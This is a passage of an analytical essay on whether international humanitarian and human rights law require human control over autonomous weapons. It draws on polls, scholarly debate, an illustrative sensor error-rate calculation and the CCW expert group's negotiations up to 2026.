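An advocate of the duty also has to show that humanity or public conscience demands human control. Human Rights Watch claims that fully autonomous weapons violate both. Opinion polls are the obvious evidence of what public conscience demands.

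In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024) surveyed a large sample of Americans to find out why people object to autonomous weapons. They considered fear of accidents, uncertainty about who would be responsible, and the belief that automated killing is undignified. Attitudes depended heavily on whether respondents thought the weapon was more prone to error than one with a human operator. They found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to be opposed.

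The research company Ipsos ran the largest polls, for campaigners against autonomous weapons. In one published in February 2021, it questioned about 19,000 adults online in 28 countries. It explained that the weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones then in use, and asked how people felt about their use in war. Just over six in ten opposed it and about two in ten supported it. In December 2018, 61 per cent were opposed across 26 countries, up from 56 per cent across 23 countries in January 2017. Two-thirds of the opponents in 2018 said one reason was that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

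In survey experiments that Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more supportive of using them when the weapons would protect American troops. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated public conscience. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had asked 1,000 Americans about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war, and 55 per cent opposed it.

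Most people surveyed evidently dislike the idea of autonomous weapons, and have for years, but it is much less clear that their dislike amounts to a legal principle. The Ipsos question did not mention what the weapon would attack or what the army would use instead, so some opponents might accept a weapon that attacks radars in an empty desert. Online samples in poorer countries also tend to include too many educated city-dwellers.

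A bigger difficulty is that the experiments suggest many people would change their minds if the weapons proved accurate or saved their own side's soldiers. The clause would then support a demand for better weapons, but not a requirement of human control regardless of performance. The "moral line" answers suggest that some people would object however well the weapons performed, but respondents picked those answers from a list and could choose more than one.

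Public conscience has sometimes influenced the law through new treaties. In the early 1990s the ICRC and others argued that deliberately blinding soldiers with lasers would offend public conscience, and in 1995 states agreed to add a protocol to the CCW banning laser weapons designed for that purpose. Their use of a protocol suggests that they did not expect the Martens Clause to ban such weapons by itself.

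### The freedom to spare a lawful target

Anyone arguing from humanity has to explain what is inhumane about a lawful strike by a machine, though they do not need a poll to do so. Shany and Shereshevsky offer an explanation that would hold even if machines complied with the law better than soldiers do. It starts from the fact that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

The philosopher Michael Walzer retells a story in *Just and Unjust Wars* that illustrates the freedom to hold fire. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the parapet, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also wrote that such a man "isn't a 'Fascist'", only a fellow creature, and that one does not feel like shooting at him.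 The law allowed Orwell to fire, and an autonomous weapon whose target profile fitted the man would have fired lawfully.

Other writers had made similar points about compassion. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argued that a machine cannot choose not to shoot, and Heyns argued that it removes the moments when a soldier sees that an attack would be lawful but awful. For Shany and Shereshevsky, compassion is only one of the reasons a soldier might hold fire, and a moral scruple or a whim would also be enough. They care about the choice itself because it means that nobody has fixed the outcome in advance.

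They connect this choice with dignity through the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of their own life. The soldier with a rifle can step outside the role that war has assigned. The soldier in the sights can hope for this, and so need not regard death as certain. If machines did all the killing, both would be caught up in a process with a fixed outcome. On this argument, a weapon can take something valuable out of war without breaking a rule.

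### Programmed mercy and human murder

The argument assumes that an autonomous weapon would attack every target the law allows, but designers could make it more restrained. Commanders already give orders stricter than the law. In July 2009, for example, General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses in Afghanistan, including some that the law would have allowed. An engineer could similarly make the radar hunter ignore any radar within 500 metres of a house.

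Shany and Shereshevsky concede that programmed restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build it. They add that such restraint would still follow a script. This reply saves part of their argument, because a list of people to spare could include stragglers and retreating soldiers, but hardly anyone would have thought to include a man holding up his trousers. With such a list, autonomy would remove only the restraint that nobody planned, which is a much smaller loss than replacing selective force with attacks on every lawful target.

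Another problem for the argument is that soldiers who can choose to spare people can also choose to murder them. Heller argues that anyone who counts the lives saved by compassion must also count the people whom soldiers kill deliberately. He cites a monitoring project that listed 20 conflicts in which more than 1,000 civilians a year were being killed intentionally. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes, and he cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

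The My Lai massacre of March 1968 shows both kinds of freedom. American soldiers murdered several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

Heller thinks a machine could do better than the soldiers at My Lai, because engineers could program it never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian. Some roboticists would require two people's permission to change such a rule. But a government that planned a massacre would leave the rule out, and would no longer need soldiers willing to take part or worry about one like Thompson.

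The two freedoms can be separated, however. A weapon could let its operator call off any strike but block an order to attack someone it had identified as a civilian. The operator could still choose to hold fire, as Orwell did, but not to kill identified civilians, as the soldiers at My Lai did. This would need a working radio link and enough time for the operator to think, so it would not suit every use, but where feasible it answers much of the objection.

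Heller doubts that sparing enemy soldiers is always good. He cites another of Walzer's stories, in which British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War noticed a German enjoying the spring weather in full view and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose.

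He also argues that mercy is rare, since nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law entitles them to. The figure rests on a finding that 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy, which does not show how often one of them had a particular man in his sights and let him go. In any case, Shany and Shereshevsky's argument requires only that mercy be possible, not that it be common or militarily useful.

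Their argument requires less control than the term "meaningful human control" suggests. They argue that a person who approves strikes proposed by a decision support system can still formally refuse, even if that person nearly always trusts the software. They compare this to the way the law holds soldiers responsible for crimes committed under pressure from their comrades. By that test, someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them still has the choice that matters, but Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude that person. The freedom to hold fire is therefore a reason to keep somebody who can refuse, but it takes a separate argument to show that this person must also understand the attack.

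### Dignity and ordinary bombardment

Other arguments from dignity concern the person who dies. Heyns argued that a person targeted by an autonomous weapon becomes an object for destruction, with no one on the other side to appeal to. Others stress that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

Heller replies that this is true of much ordinary warfare. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet do not see the people below as individuals. Gunners who use radar to locate and shell an enemy battery do not know who is standing beside the guns. In "signature strikes", American drone operators killed men because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing their names. A victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine launched the bomb, so the loss of hope can hardly depend on which it was.

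The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen has answered with evidence from Yemen that people suffer particular distress at the prospect of death by drone. But Heller points out that people piloted those drones, so the evidence shows a fear of remote killing in general. He also quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that a human killer might be worse, because the victim dies knowing that someone could have shown pity and did not.

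IHL allows gunners to kill soldiers they cannot see, so the humanity it already requires cannot include recognising each victim as an individual. A critic can respond that bombing from 25,000 feet is an affront to dignity too. That may be right ethically, and Heller admits that nobody can refute someone who believes death by machine is dehumanising whatever the consequences, but it does not work as an argument about existing law.

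The comparison with bombardment is less convincing at close range. Heyns (2017) describes how whoever launched a weapon had to be where it was fired, until armed drones let them sit on the other side of the world. Distance does not always stop people from seeing each other, though. Heller writes that drone operators see their targets as little more than moving smudges, but in May 2023, near Bakhmut in Ukraine, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to the Ukrainian drone above him to stop attacking. Its crew understood, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him into captivity. Replacing this crew with an autonomous weapon would remove a chance of mercy that a bomber crew never had. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that would replace a rifleman or the operator of a small drone, and has hardly any force against the radar hunter.

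### From general principles to a rule

Even a good moral reason for human control needs a legal basis. Within IHL, Shany and Shereshevsky suggest the Martens Clause or the "elementary considerations of humanity" that the International Court of Justice invoked in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had killed 44 British sailors. The Hague treaty on sea mines applied only in wartime, so the Court relied on general principles, including humanity, to hold that Albania should have warned the ships. Judges can thus derive a concrete duty from humanity. But few people would dispute a state's duty to warn others of a known minefield, whereas states openly disagree about human control.

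In a more recent attempt to derive a duty from general principles, the ICRC published guidance in 2009 on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. No rule of IHL required an attacker to capture such a person where possible instead of killing them, but the ICRC derived a duty to use no more force than necessary from the principles of humanity and military necessity. Important states and military lawyers rejected the guidance. Shany and Shereshevsky expect a similar duty of human control to meet the same resistance, especially from people who think autonomous weapons would save lives, and a rule that major armed forces reject will not be widely obeyed.

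A more serious risk, in their view, is that if humanitarian lawyers can derive new duties from the principle of humanity, military lawyers can derive new freedoms from the principle of military necessity. Military lawyers might use that principle to justify attacks on a militant group's financial assets, or a refusal to let relief supplies through. The law would become less certain, and soldiers follow clear rules more reliably than vague ones.

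Shany and Shereshevsky think their argument carries less of this risk, because nobody contests that IHL permits force without requiring it. But the conclusion they draw from this is contested, and they would prefer a new treaty to a reinterpretation of existing ones.

### Human rights law

Shany and Shereshevsky regard human rights law as a firmer basis than IHL for the argument from dignity while states negotiate. Dignity is a founding value of human rights law, whereas IHL protects it only in particular respects, such as by prohibiting humiliating treatment. Heyns had argued that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life, and that a person must therefore deliberate before using lethal force.

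The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took up part of this argument in its General Comment 36. It said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should not develop and use them until it has been established that their use complies with that right and with other international law. Heyns and Shany both sat on the Committee at the time, so the comment is not independent support for their views. The comment is also not binding, and Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it leaves these questions unanswered.

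The main obstacle to relying on human rights law is that IHL also governs war. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that IHL, as the more specific law (*lex specialis*), determines whether a killing in hostilities is arbitrary. If IHL permits a strike, human rights law would seem to impose no further limit.

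Shany and Shereshevsky reply that IHL is the more specific law only on matters it deals with. Lawyers already turn to human rights law for privacy and data protection in wartime, because IHL has little to say about them. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human control is another such matter. IHL neither requires nor rejects it, so a human rights rule requiring it would not conflict with IHL.

The comparison with privacy is strained, because IHL has few rules on personal data but many on whom an attacker may kill and how. Just before its passage on autonomous weapons, General Comment 36 states that lethal force consistent with IHL is "in general, not arbitrary". That wording allows exceptions, but Shany and Shereshevsky admit that courts have almost never applied human rights law to the choice of targets in battle. Some states also deny that their human rights obligations extend to people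 they attack abroad. The United States, for instance, holds that the Covenant applies only within its territory.

Human rights law is much stronger away from the fighting. In *Defending the Boundary* (2017), Maya Brehm, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, explains that IHL sometimes allows force against people because of the category they belong to, whereas human rights law generally requires a justification for using force against the particular person. A weapon that acts on a target profile can meet the first standard but hardly ever the second. Brehm concludes that outside hostilities, a human must be personally involved in every use of force. During hostilities, she asks for active and constant control over every attack, with limits on area and time that let people notice changes and respond.

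In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's conviction of three former East German leaders over deaths at the border with West Germany. East Germany had installed mines there, and devices that fired on anyone who touched a tripwire. The Court condemned their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", as well as the orders telling guards to "annihilate" people who tried to cross. A guard under such orders offered little more protection than a tripwire, which supports the view that a person's presence matters only if that person is free not to shoot.

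That judgment concerned a border in peacetime, but an armed force could face the same issue when it guards a base or polices occupied territory. Human rights law would be a serious obstacle to letting a sentry gun fire at whoever crossed a line, even if the gun never malfunctioned. It would be a much smaller obstacle for the radar hunter's commander, who is attacking enemy air defences in open battle.

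Even where human rights law applies in battle, Shany and Shereshevsky do not regard the requirement as absolute. Civilians near a target also have a right to life, which counts in favour of an autonomous weapon if it would kill fewer of them. They propose requiring a state to show, in its legal review of the weapon, that better compliance with IHL would make up for the loss of humanity and dignity. The reviewer would then have to decide how many lives saved would outweigh the lost chance of a soldier holding fire, and neither IHL nor human rights law provides a method for deciding this.

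## How far in advance a human may judge an attack

The radar hunter's commander judges the attack once, before releasing the munition, which may then strike up to four hours later and anywhere within 100 square kilometres. Lawyers who agree that a human must judge an attack still disagree about how long before the strike the human may do so and how wide an area the judgement may cover. They disagree partly about what "attack" means, because the duties to verify the target, weigh the harm and stop if something changes all apply to attacks.

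### When an attack begins

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle, since the bullet arrives almost at once. But an attack with the radar hunter might begin when the commander releases it, when it reaches the area and starts searching, or when its sensor finds a match.

Military lawyers faced the same problem with mines. In a 1982 survey, members of the International Society of Military Law and the Law of War generally felt that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers someone. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report that the ICRC co-wrote, applies this idea to autonomous weapons and concludes that the attack starts at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, even before its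 sensors detect it.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), three SIPRI researchers, consider the matter less settled. They point out that direct danger could also begin later, when the weapon identifies a possible target or selects it. They suggest that lawyers could instead look for the act that sets the attack in motion. *Amended Protocol II* seems to take this approach, since it bans the indiscriminate use of mines and defines such use by how soldiers place them. For an autonomous weapon, the nearest equivalent to placement is probably activation, except perhaps when a crew switches the weapon on at a distance and it begins to search only on arrival.

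In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the United States told the GGE that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. The second claim is plausible. If a ship's crew leaves its close-in gun switched on for a week and no missile appears, it would be strange to say that the ship was carrying out an attack throughout that time.

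The ICRC counts each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, but dates every attack from the weapon's activation. On this reading, the idle gun has attacked nobody, but if it fires at a missile on the seventh day, that attack began a week earlier, perhaps before the enemy had loaded the missile. The ICRC's main reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation. This argument partly assumes its conclusion, and it is not quite true of a supervised gun, whose crew can still assess a target and intervene after activation. The ICRC's comparison with mines is better support. Dating attacks from activation does little harm if it means only that the crew must make its legal assessments before turning the gun on.

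### One attack or several

The radar hunter has a single warhead, so it can make only one strike. If a commander releases five of them over the same area with one order, the law must be applied to either one attack or several. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes a workshop of 27 legal experts, some of whom held that "every shot is an attack", which would make this five attacks. The number matters because each new attack needs a new legal assessment.

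Whether a release of several munitions counts as one attack or several can also change the outcome of the proportionality test. Suppose a commander releases five munitions, expecting four to destroy radars in open desert and the fifth to hit a radar beside a clinic, killing ten civilians. If the release is one attack, the commander weighs the ten deaths against the loss of five radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs them against the loss of one radar, and that strike may be unlawful even though the release as a whole looks acceptable.

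Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, insist that the military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes, such as those on several parts of one air-defence system, but requires the whole to be a finite event with defined limits. Unconnected strikes must each be proportionate. Even when strikes are connected, the commander may credit each one only with what it contributes to the result. If five strikes together disable an air-defence system, weighing the harm from each against the value of disabling the entire system would count the same advantage five times.

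Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives in a city, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. For example, an air force may not flatten a whole district because it contains three separate barracks. A commander who releases five radar-hunting weapons over a city and defines the target as "the radars in the city" seems to be doing something similar.

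The munitions do not destroy what lies between the radars, so someone defending their use could reply that they attack each objective separately, as the article requires. This is a good reply if the sensors work. If they fail, the mistaken strikes will hit whatever stands between the radars, and nobody will have assessed those places individually. The article's prohibition does not apply in empty desert. *Amended Protocol II* applies the same prohibition to mines, so states evidently thought it could matter for weapons that their victims set off.

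Bruun and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about a wider version of this problem. An attack must have a "specific military objective", which lawyers have traditionally understood as one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some thought the term could also cover a class of objects, such as tanks. Others warned that this comes close to merging separate targets. If the traditional meaning applies strictly, the radar hunter is unlawful even over desert, because its commander has not identified a particular radar.

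### The duty to call it off

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack under Article 57(2)(b) depends more on when the attack begins than on how many attacks there are. If the attack begins at activation, the duty lasts for the whole flight, and a crew that sees people gathering around a radar in the second hour must call the munition back if the harm would now be excessive. If the attack begins only when the sensor finds a match, the duty arises a moment before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. The crew would still have the vaguer duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which covers military operations in general.

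Several states think the duty to cancel an attack requires a person who can intervene. But according to Bruun and colleagues, Germany told the GGE in 2020 that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself if necessary. Other states object, according to Boulanin and colleagues, that a duty to supervise would cast doubt on "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

The example of those missiles is a good argument against an absolute duty to supervise, but a poor one for long searches. Little can change in the minute a missile takes to reach a tank in plain view, but much can change in four hours. The ICRC says attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. That standard excuses the missile crew, but not necessarily an army that could have fitted a radio link to the radar hunter and chose not to. The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor an autonomous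 weapon and switch it off in time. Where the user cannot do so, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup in case that mechanism fails.

### Every possible strike, or a reasonable judgement

The ICRC's test is that users must establish before activation that every possible strike would be lawful. This follows from its view of when attacks begin. Users have to limit the targets, area, time and number of strikes until one judgement can cover all the possibilities, but they do not have to picture each strike individually.

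The commander using the radar-hunting munition therefore does not need to know which radar it will find. But the commander must be able to say that any object it could strike before the search ends would be a military objective, and that no strike would cause excessive harm to nearby civilians. If one of the possible radars is on the roof of an occupied block of flats, the commander has to exclude that part of the area or not launch the munition.

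The United States asks for less. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, selecting targets that the commander did not know of when the weapon was activated. Bruun and colleagues quote another passage from it that requires commanders to assess in good faith the information they have when they decide, and they understand the United States to accept some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, as long as it keeps to its target profile and to an area fixed beforehand. In 2024 the United States still defined these weapons as ones that people can rely on to select and engage targets.

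In its 2020 submission, quoted by Bruun and colleagues, Germany said that humans need not exercise physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon, once activated, will act foreseeably and in line with the law and their intentions.

The ICRC and the United States disagree more about what the judgement must cover than about how certain it must be. The ICRC expects the commander to judge each possible strike, whereas the United States lets the commander judge a type of target within an area. Neither demands certainty, and the ICRC limits its test to reasonably foreseeable changes. Good faith alone is not enough, because a sincere commander who ignores an available report has not taken feasible precautions. Bruun and colleagues cite Sandoz and colleagues, who wrote that even slight doubt about a target obliges the commander to seek more information. A commander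 who has never seen the target nearly always has slight doubt, so using an autonomous weapon requires more reconnaissance before launch.

The two tests give the same answer for many attacks, but they could give different answers if the area contained a dozen military radars and a civilian airport whose radar had been off for a week. A commander who reasonably believed that the airport's radar would stay off could launch under the American standard. Under the ICRC's test, the radar being switched back on is a foreseeable change, so the commander would probably have to keep the munition away from the airport.

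Some lawyers think that a judgement made when the weapon is activated comes too early. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a post that the European Society of International Law (ESIL) published after a GGE meeting in April 2018, argues that people must make legal judgements in real time whenever they use force. Otherwise, it claims, a court could hardly establish what the operator intended. The chair's summary of the GGE's 2019 discussions (UN, 2019) also records a view that human judgement must be close in time to the attack to be meaningful.

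A judgement made long before an attack may rest on information that has gone out of date. How fast that happens depends on the place. A judgement about the open sea may hold for a day, whereas one about a market may be wrong within minutes. This is a better reason for wanting a recent judgement than the argument from intention, which is weak because someone who posts a letter bomb intends the explosion even though it happens days later.

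### Who judges what, when and where

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that IHL gives no general answer to how much human involvement it requires. They divide the problem into who must make judgements, about what, when, and in relation to which places, and report what states have said about each.

Some states hold that one commander must be responsible for the decision to use the weapon, because that person is best placed to assess the circumstances. Others let many people in the chain of command share the responsibility, which critics fear will allow each of them to blame the rest. When responsibility is shared, some of the judgements behind an attack may also be old. The radar hunter's engineers may have settled the target profile two years before the launch, analysts may have studied the area a week before, and the commander may have read their report that morning. The decision to launch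 would then depend partly on information that is two years old.

The hardest question about what people must judge is how far they may rely on indirect signs. Some states presume that anyone or anything in a defined zone of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a lawful target. Some would also use height, age or gait to help tell combatants from civilians. Boulanin and colleagues note that IHL does not expressly forbid such indicators, but they doubt that an attacker may rely on them alone. A radar can be identified by its signal much more reliably than a soldier can by their gait.

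The most common view is that the judgement must come closer to the strike where conditions change quickly or civilians are more likely to be present. Others infer from the duty of constant care that somebody must keep judging throughout the operation. States agree that limits on area make a weapon's effects easier to foresee, but they have not specified how far it may travel or how wide an area it may search. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the combination of search length, radio link and surroundings may matter most. For example, a long search may be acceptable over empty sea with a good radio link, but may not be over farmland without one.

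### A calculation with invented figures

Bruun and colleagues recommend that states compare their interpretations by working through concrete scenarios. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the radar hunter's area contains 200 objects that give off signals but are not targets, such as weather radars and airport equipment. The sensor has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly matching each one to a target, independently of the others.

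The probability that the sensor correctly ignores one such object is 0.995, and the probability that it correctly ignores all 200 is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one wrong match is therefore about 63 per cent. Since the munition strikes the first thing it matches, this is also the chance of a wrong strike if it meets all 200 objects without finding a real radar first. In general, with *n* objects and an error rate of *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

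| Objects that are not targets | Error rate per object | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | about 63% |
| 20 | 0.5% | about 10% |
| 200 | 0.05% | about 10% |
| 200 | 0.005% | about 1% |

A commander who cuts the number of objects from 200 to 20 reduces the danger as much as an engineer who cuts the sensor's error rate to a tenth. The commander's method is usually easier. If the objects are evenly spread, the weapon searches ten square kilometres instead of 100. If they are vehicles driving past at 50 an hour, it searches for 24 minutes instead of four hours. The engineer has to prove that the improvement is real. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.005 per cent, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a wrong match, in conditions that resemble the battlefield.

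The type of target also affects the result, because it determines how many other objects look similar. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that searches for a type of military submarine with one that searches for ordinary trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but fleeing civilians may be driving the same model of truck as the soldiers.

Limits on area, time and target type thus give the commander much of the control that would otherwise require a person to watch the munition. States that disagree about human control can often accept these limits. The American working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives geographic boundaries as one way to use even simple automation properly. SIPRI found that experts wanted limits on the weapon's settings and on where it operates, along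 with some human interaction with it, whether or not they expected technology to solve the legal problems.

Searching smaller areas does not reduce the danger if the commander just launches more often. Ten searches with 20 objects each cover 200 objects, so the chance of at least one wrong strike is again 63 per cent. Dividing the area helps only if somebody checks the next part between launches and cancels the search if it looks wrong. How the attacks are counted matters in practice, because a commander who treats all ten launches as one attack may see no need for a new assessment.

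The law does not specify an acceptable error rate, so the table does not show which of these searches are lawful. Taken literally, the ICRC's test would exclude all of them, because each could end in a strike on a civilian object. Its proposed treaty would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, which makes the error rate much less important. Under a standard of reasonable judgement, the search with 200 objects still looks indefensible, because the commander should expect a mistake. A 10 per cent risk is harder to judge, and much depends on whether the weapon is likely to mistake an unstaffed weather station or an ambulance with a powerful radio for a target.

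The commander also could not dismiss the 63 per cent case as an accident. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended strike does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker took sufficient care. The commander would not have known which object the munition would hit, but would have known that it was more likely than not to hit a wrong one.

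### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true of software. Suppose the sensor works perfectly except on one day in 200, when a fault makes it match everything. The average error rate is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance that a particular flight ends in a wrong strike falls from 63 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the force releases 200 munitions on the day of the fault, all of them may hit the wrong thing. An enemy can cause a similar failure by imitating a military radar's signal near civilian buildings, and the ICRC expects users to consider such deception before activation.

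The calculation also covers only mistaken identity. A munition can identify its target correctly and still make an unlawful strike because the surroundings have changed, as when a mobile radar parks beside people queuing for water. The target's legal status can also change. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to drive soldiers to the front, and the vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A munition that recognised the vehicle perfectly would have an error rate of zero and could still destroy it after the army had returned it to its owner.

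With weapons that target people, a correct match is even less proof that the target is lawful, because a soldier who is surrendering or unconscious may still fit the profile. The ICRC warns that using weapons that cannot recognise such people may, in some circumstances, breach the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). It sees this danger particularly in swarms, which could be expected to strike many soldiers already out of the fight. A shorter search does not solve the problem, since a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The user would have to make the judgement so soon before the strike that they were in effect choosing the person, and the weapon would then hardly be autonomous.

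## Whether agreement among states has made human control law

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, does not mention human control. States can still make it law without a new treaty, by agreeing on what an existing treaty means or by acting in a way that creates customary law. Since 2019 they have adopted several texts on autonomous weapons that mention human control or something close to it.

### The legal tests

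Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention covers later agreements between a treaty's parties about its meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explained that the parties must share an understanding of the treaty, know that they share it, and accept it. They need not intend the agreement itself to be binding, so a diplomatic report can qualify. But adopting a text by consensus is not enough on its own, because it only requires that nobody formally object, and delegations may stay silent while reading the text in different ways.

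The agreement must also include all the parties. In a case against Japan decided in 2014, Australia asked the International Court of Justice to interpret the 1946 whaling convention in light of resolutions by the International Whaling Commission. The Court refused to treat the resolutions as later agreements because many had passed without the support of all the convention's parties, and in particular without Japan's.

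A rule becomes customary law only if states generally follow it and accept that the law requires them to (*opinio juris*). In a leading case from 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to accept seabed boundaries equally distant from each country's coast. Several states had drawn such boundaries elsewhere, but the International Court of Justice found no evidence that they had felt legally obliged to. It also looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by states whose interests the rule specially affects, which for autonomous weapons would include the states that build and use them. A custom does not bind a state that persistently objected to it as it formed.

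### From guiding principles to a draft text

The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then handed the subject to the GGE. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed later that year. The wording on the human role is cautious. "Human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, "should" ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction is needed depends partly on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

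The group's 2019 report was firmer about who applies the law. The American delegation recalled in 2026 that states had agreed in it that human beings must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command and control. The delegation's statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record. In 2023 the group added that control over these weapons is needed to comply with the law, but did not specify that a human must exercise that control.

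From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text" on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks. A November 2024 version would have prohibited systems that operate without human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, no longer contained that prohibition. It stated instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law.

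States "should" ensure this through five measures. They should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters by itself, and ensure that it deactivates itself or that its users can deactivate it in time. They should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. All this was provisional, because no part would count as agreed until there was consensus on the whole.

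The chair had sorted the draft into "boxes", including one on existing IHL and one on obligations specific to these weapons. In January 2026 his team presented a version that moved human judgement and control from the first of these boxes to the second, according to Acheson (2026), *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The move could suggest that human control was a new requirement. The NGO Article 36 attached less importance to the phrase itself, and had called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that more specific rules must fill in, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

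### The argument over one paragraph

When the group met for the last time under its old mandate, on 31 August 2026, the draft stated that "human judgement and control" were needed to uphold compliance with international law. The chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgement" and adding that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL.

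Delegations disagreed about the change of order. Israel thought the old phrase made it too easy to infer a duty of continuous control. Pakistan objected that the new phrase expressly described only the judgement as human, so a machine might do the controlling. Belgium reminded the others that even the old phrase had been a compromise for states that wanted "meaningful human control". The United Kingdom supported the change because it considered control by people only one of the kinds of control that compliance may require.

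States objected to the added sentence for opposite reasons. Israel wanted to delete the condition that people make a determination, arguing that IHL does not require one and that the paragraph should concern the legal outcome, not the process. Norway and Pakistan feared that a determination before activation would be enough to satisfy the paragraph. Pakistan's delegate said a commander could satisfy it by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even without the capacity to limit what the weapon did next. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

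Ireland proposed that people must also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous one may be able to abort an attack by itself after its operators no longer can. Norway read Ireland's wording to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. It did not think this required constant control.

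The commander of the radar hunter could satisfy Israel's version by setting suitable limits before launch. The launch might not satisfy Ireland's version if the enemy is likely to jam the link. As Norway reads it, the commander would need a working link only if the law required a fresh judgement during the flight, for instance because people might gather near a radar. The United States proposed listing measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible", which is close to the duty Article 57 already imposes.

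### What the report kept and what it lost

On the last evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats finish after the deadline. The report therefore counts as adopted on 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair presented it to the CCW's parties the following week and, according to the United Nations transcript, described "a requirement" of control and human judgement. Human Rights Watch also says the report affirms the need for both, but it lists several things the text lost and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened it.

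| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is needed | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Purpose | Compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict (the chair's account) or with IHL only (Human Rights Watch's) |
| Measures | Five, which states "should" ensure | A list remains, including a measure on mission parameters |
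| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account in both | References removed |
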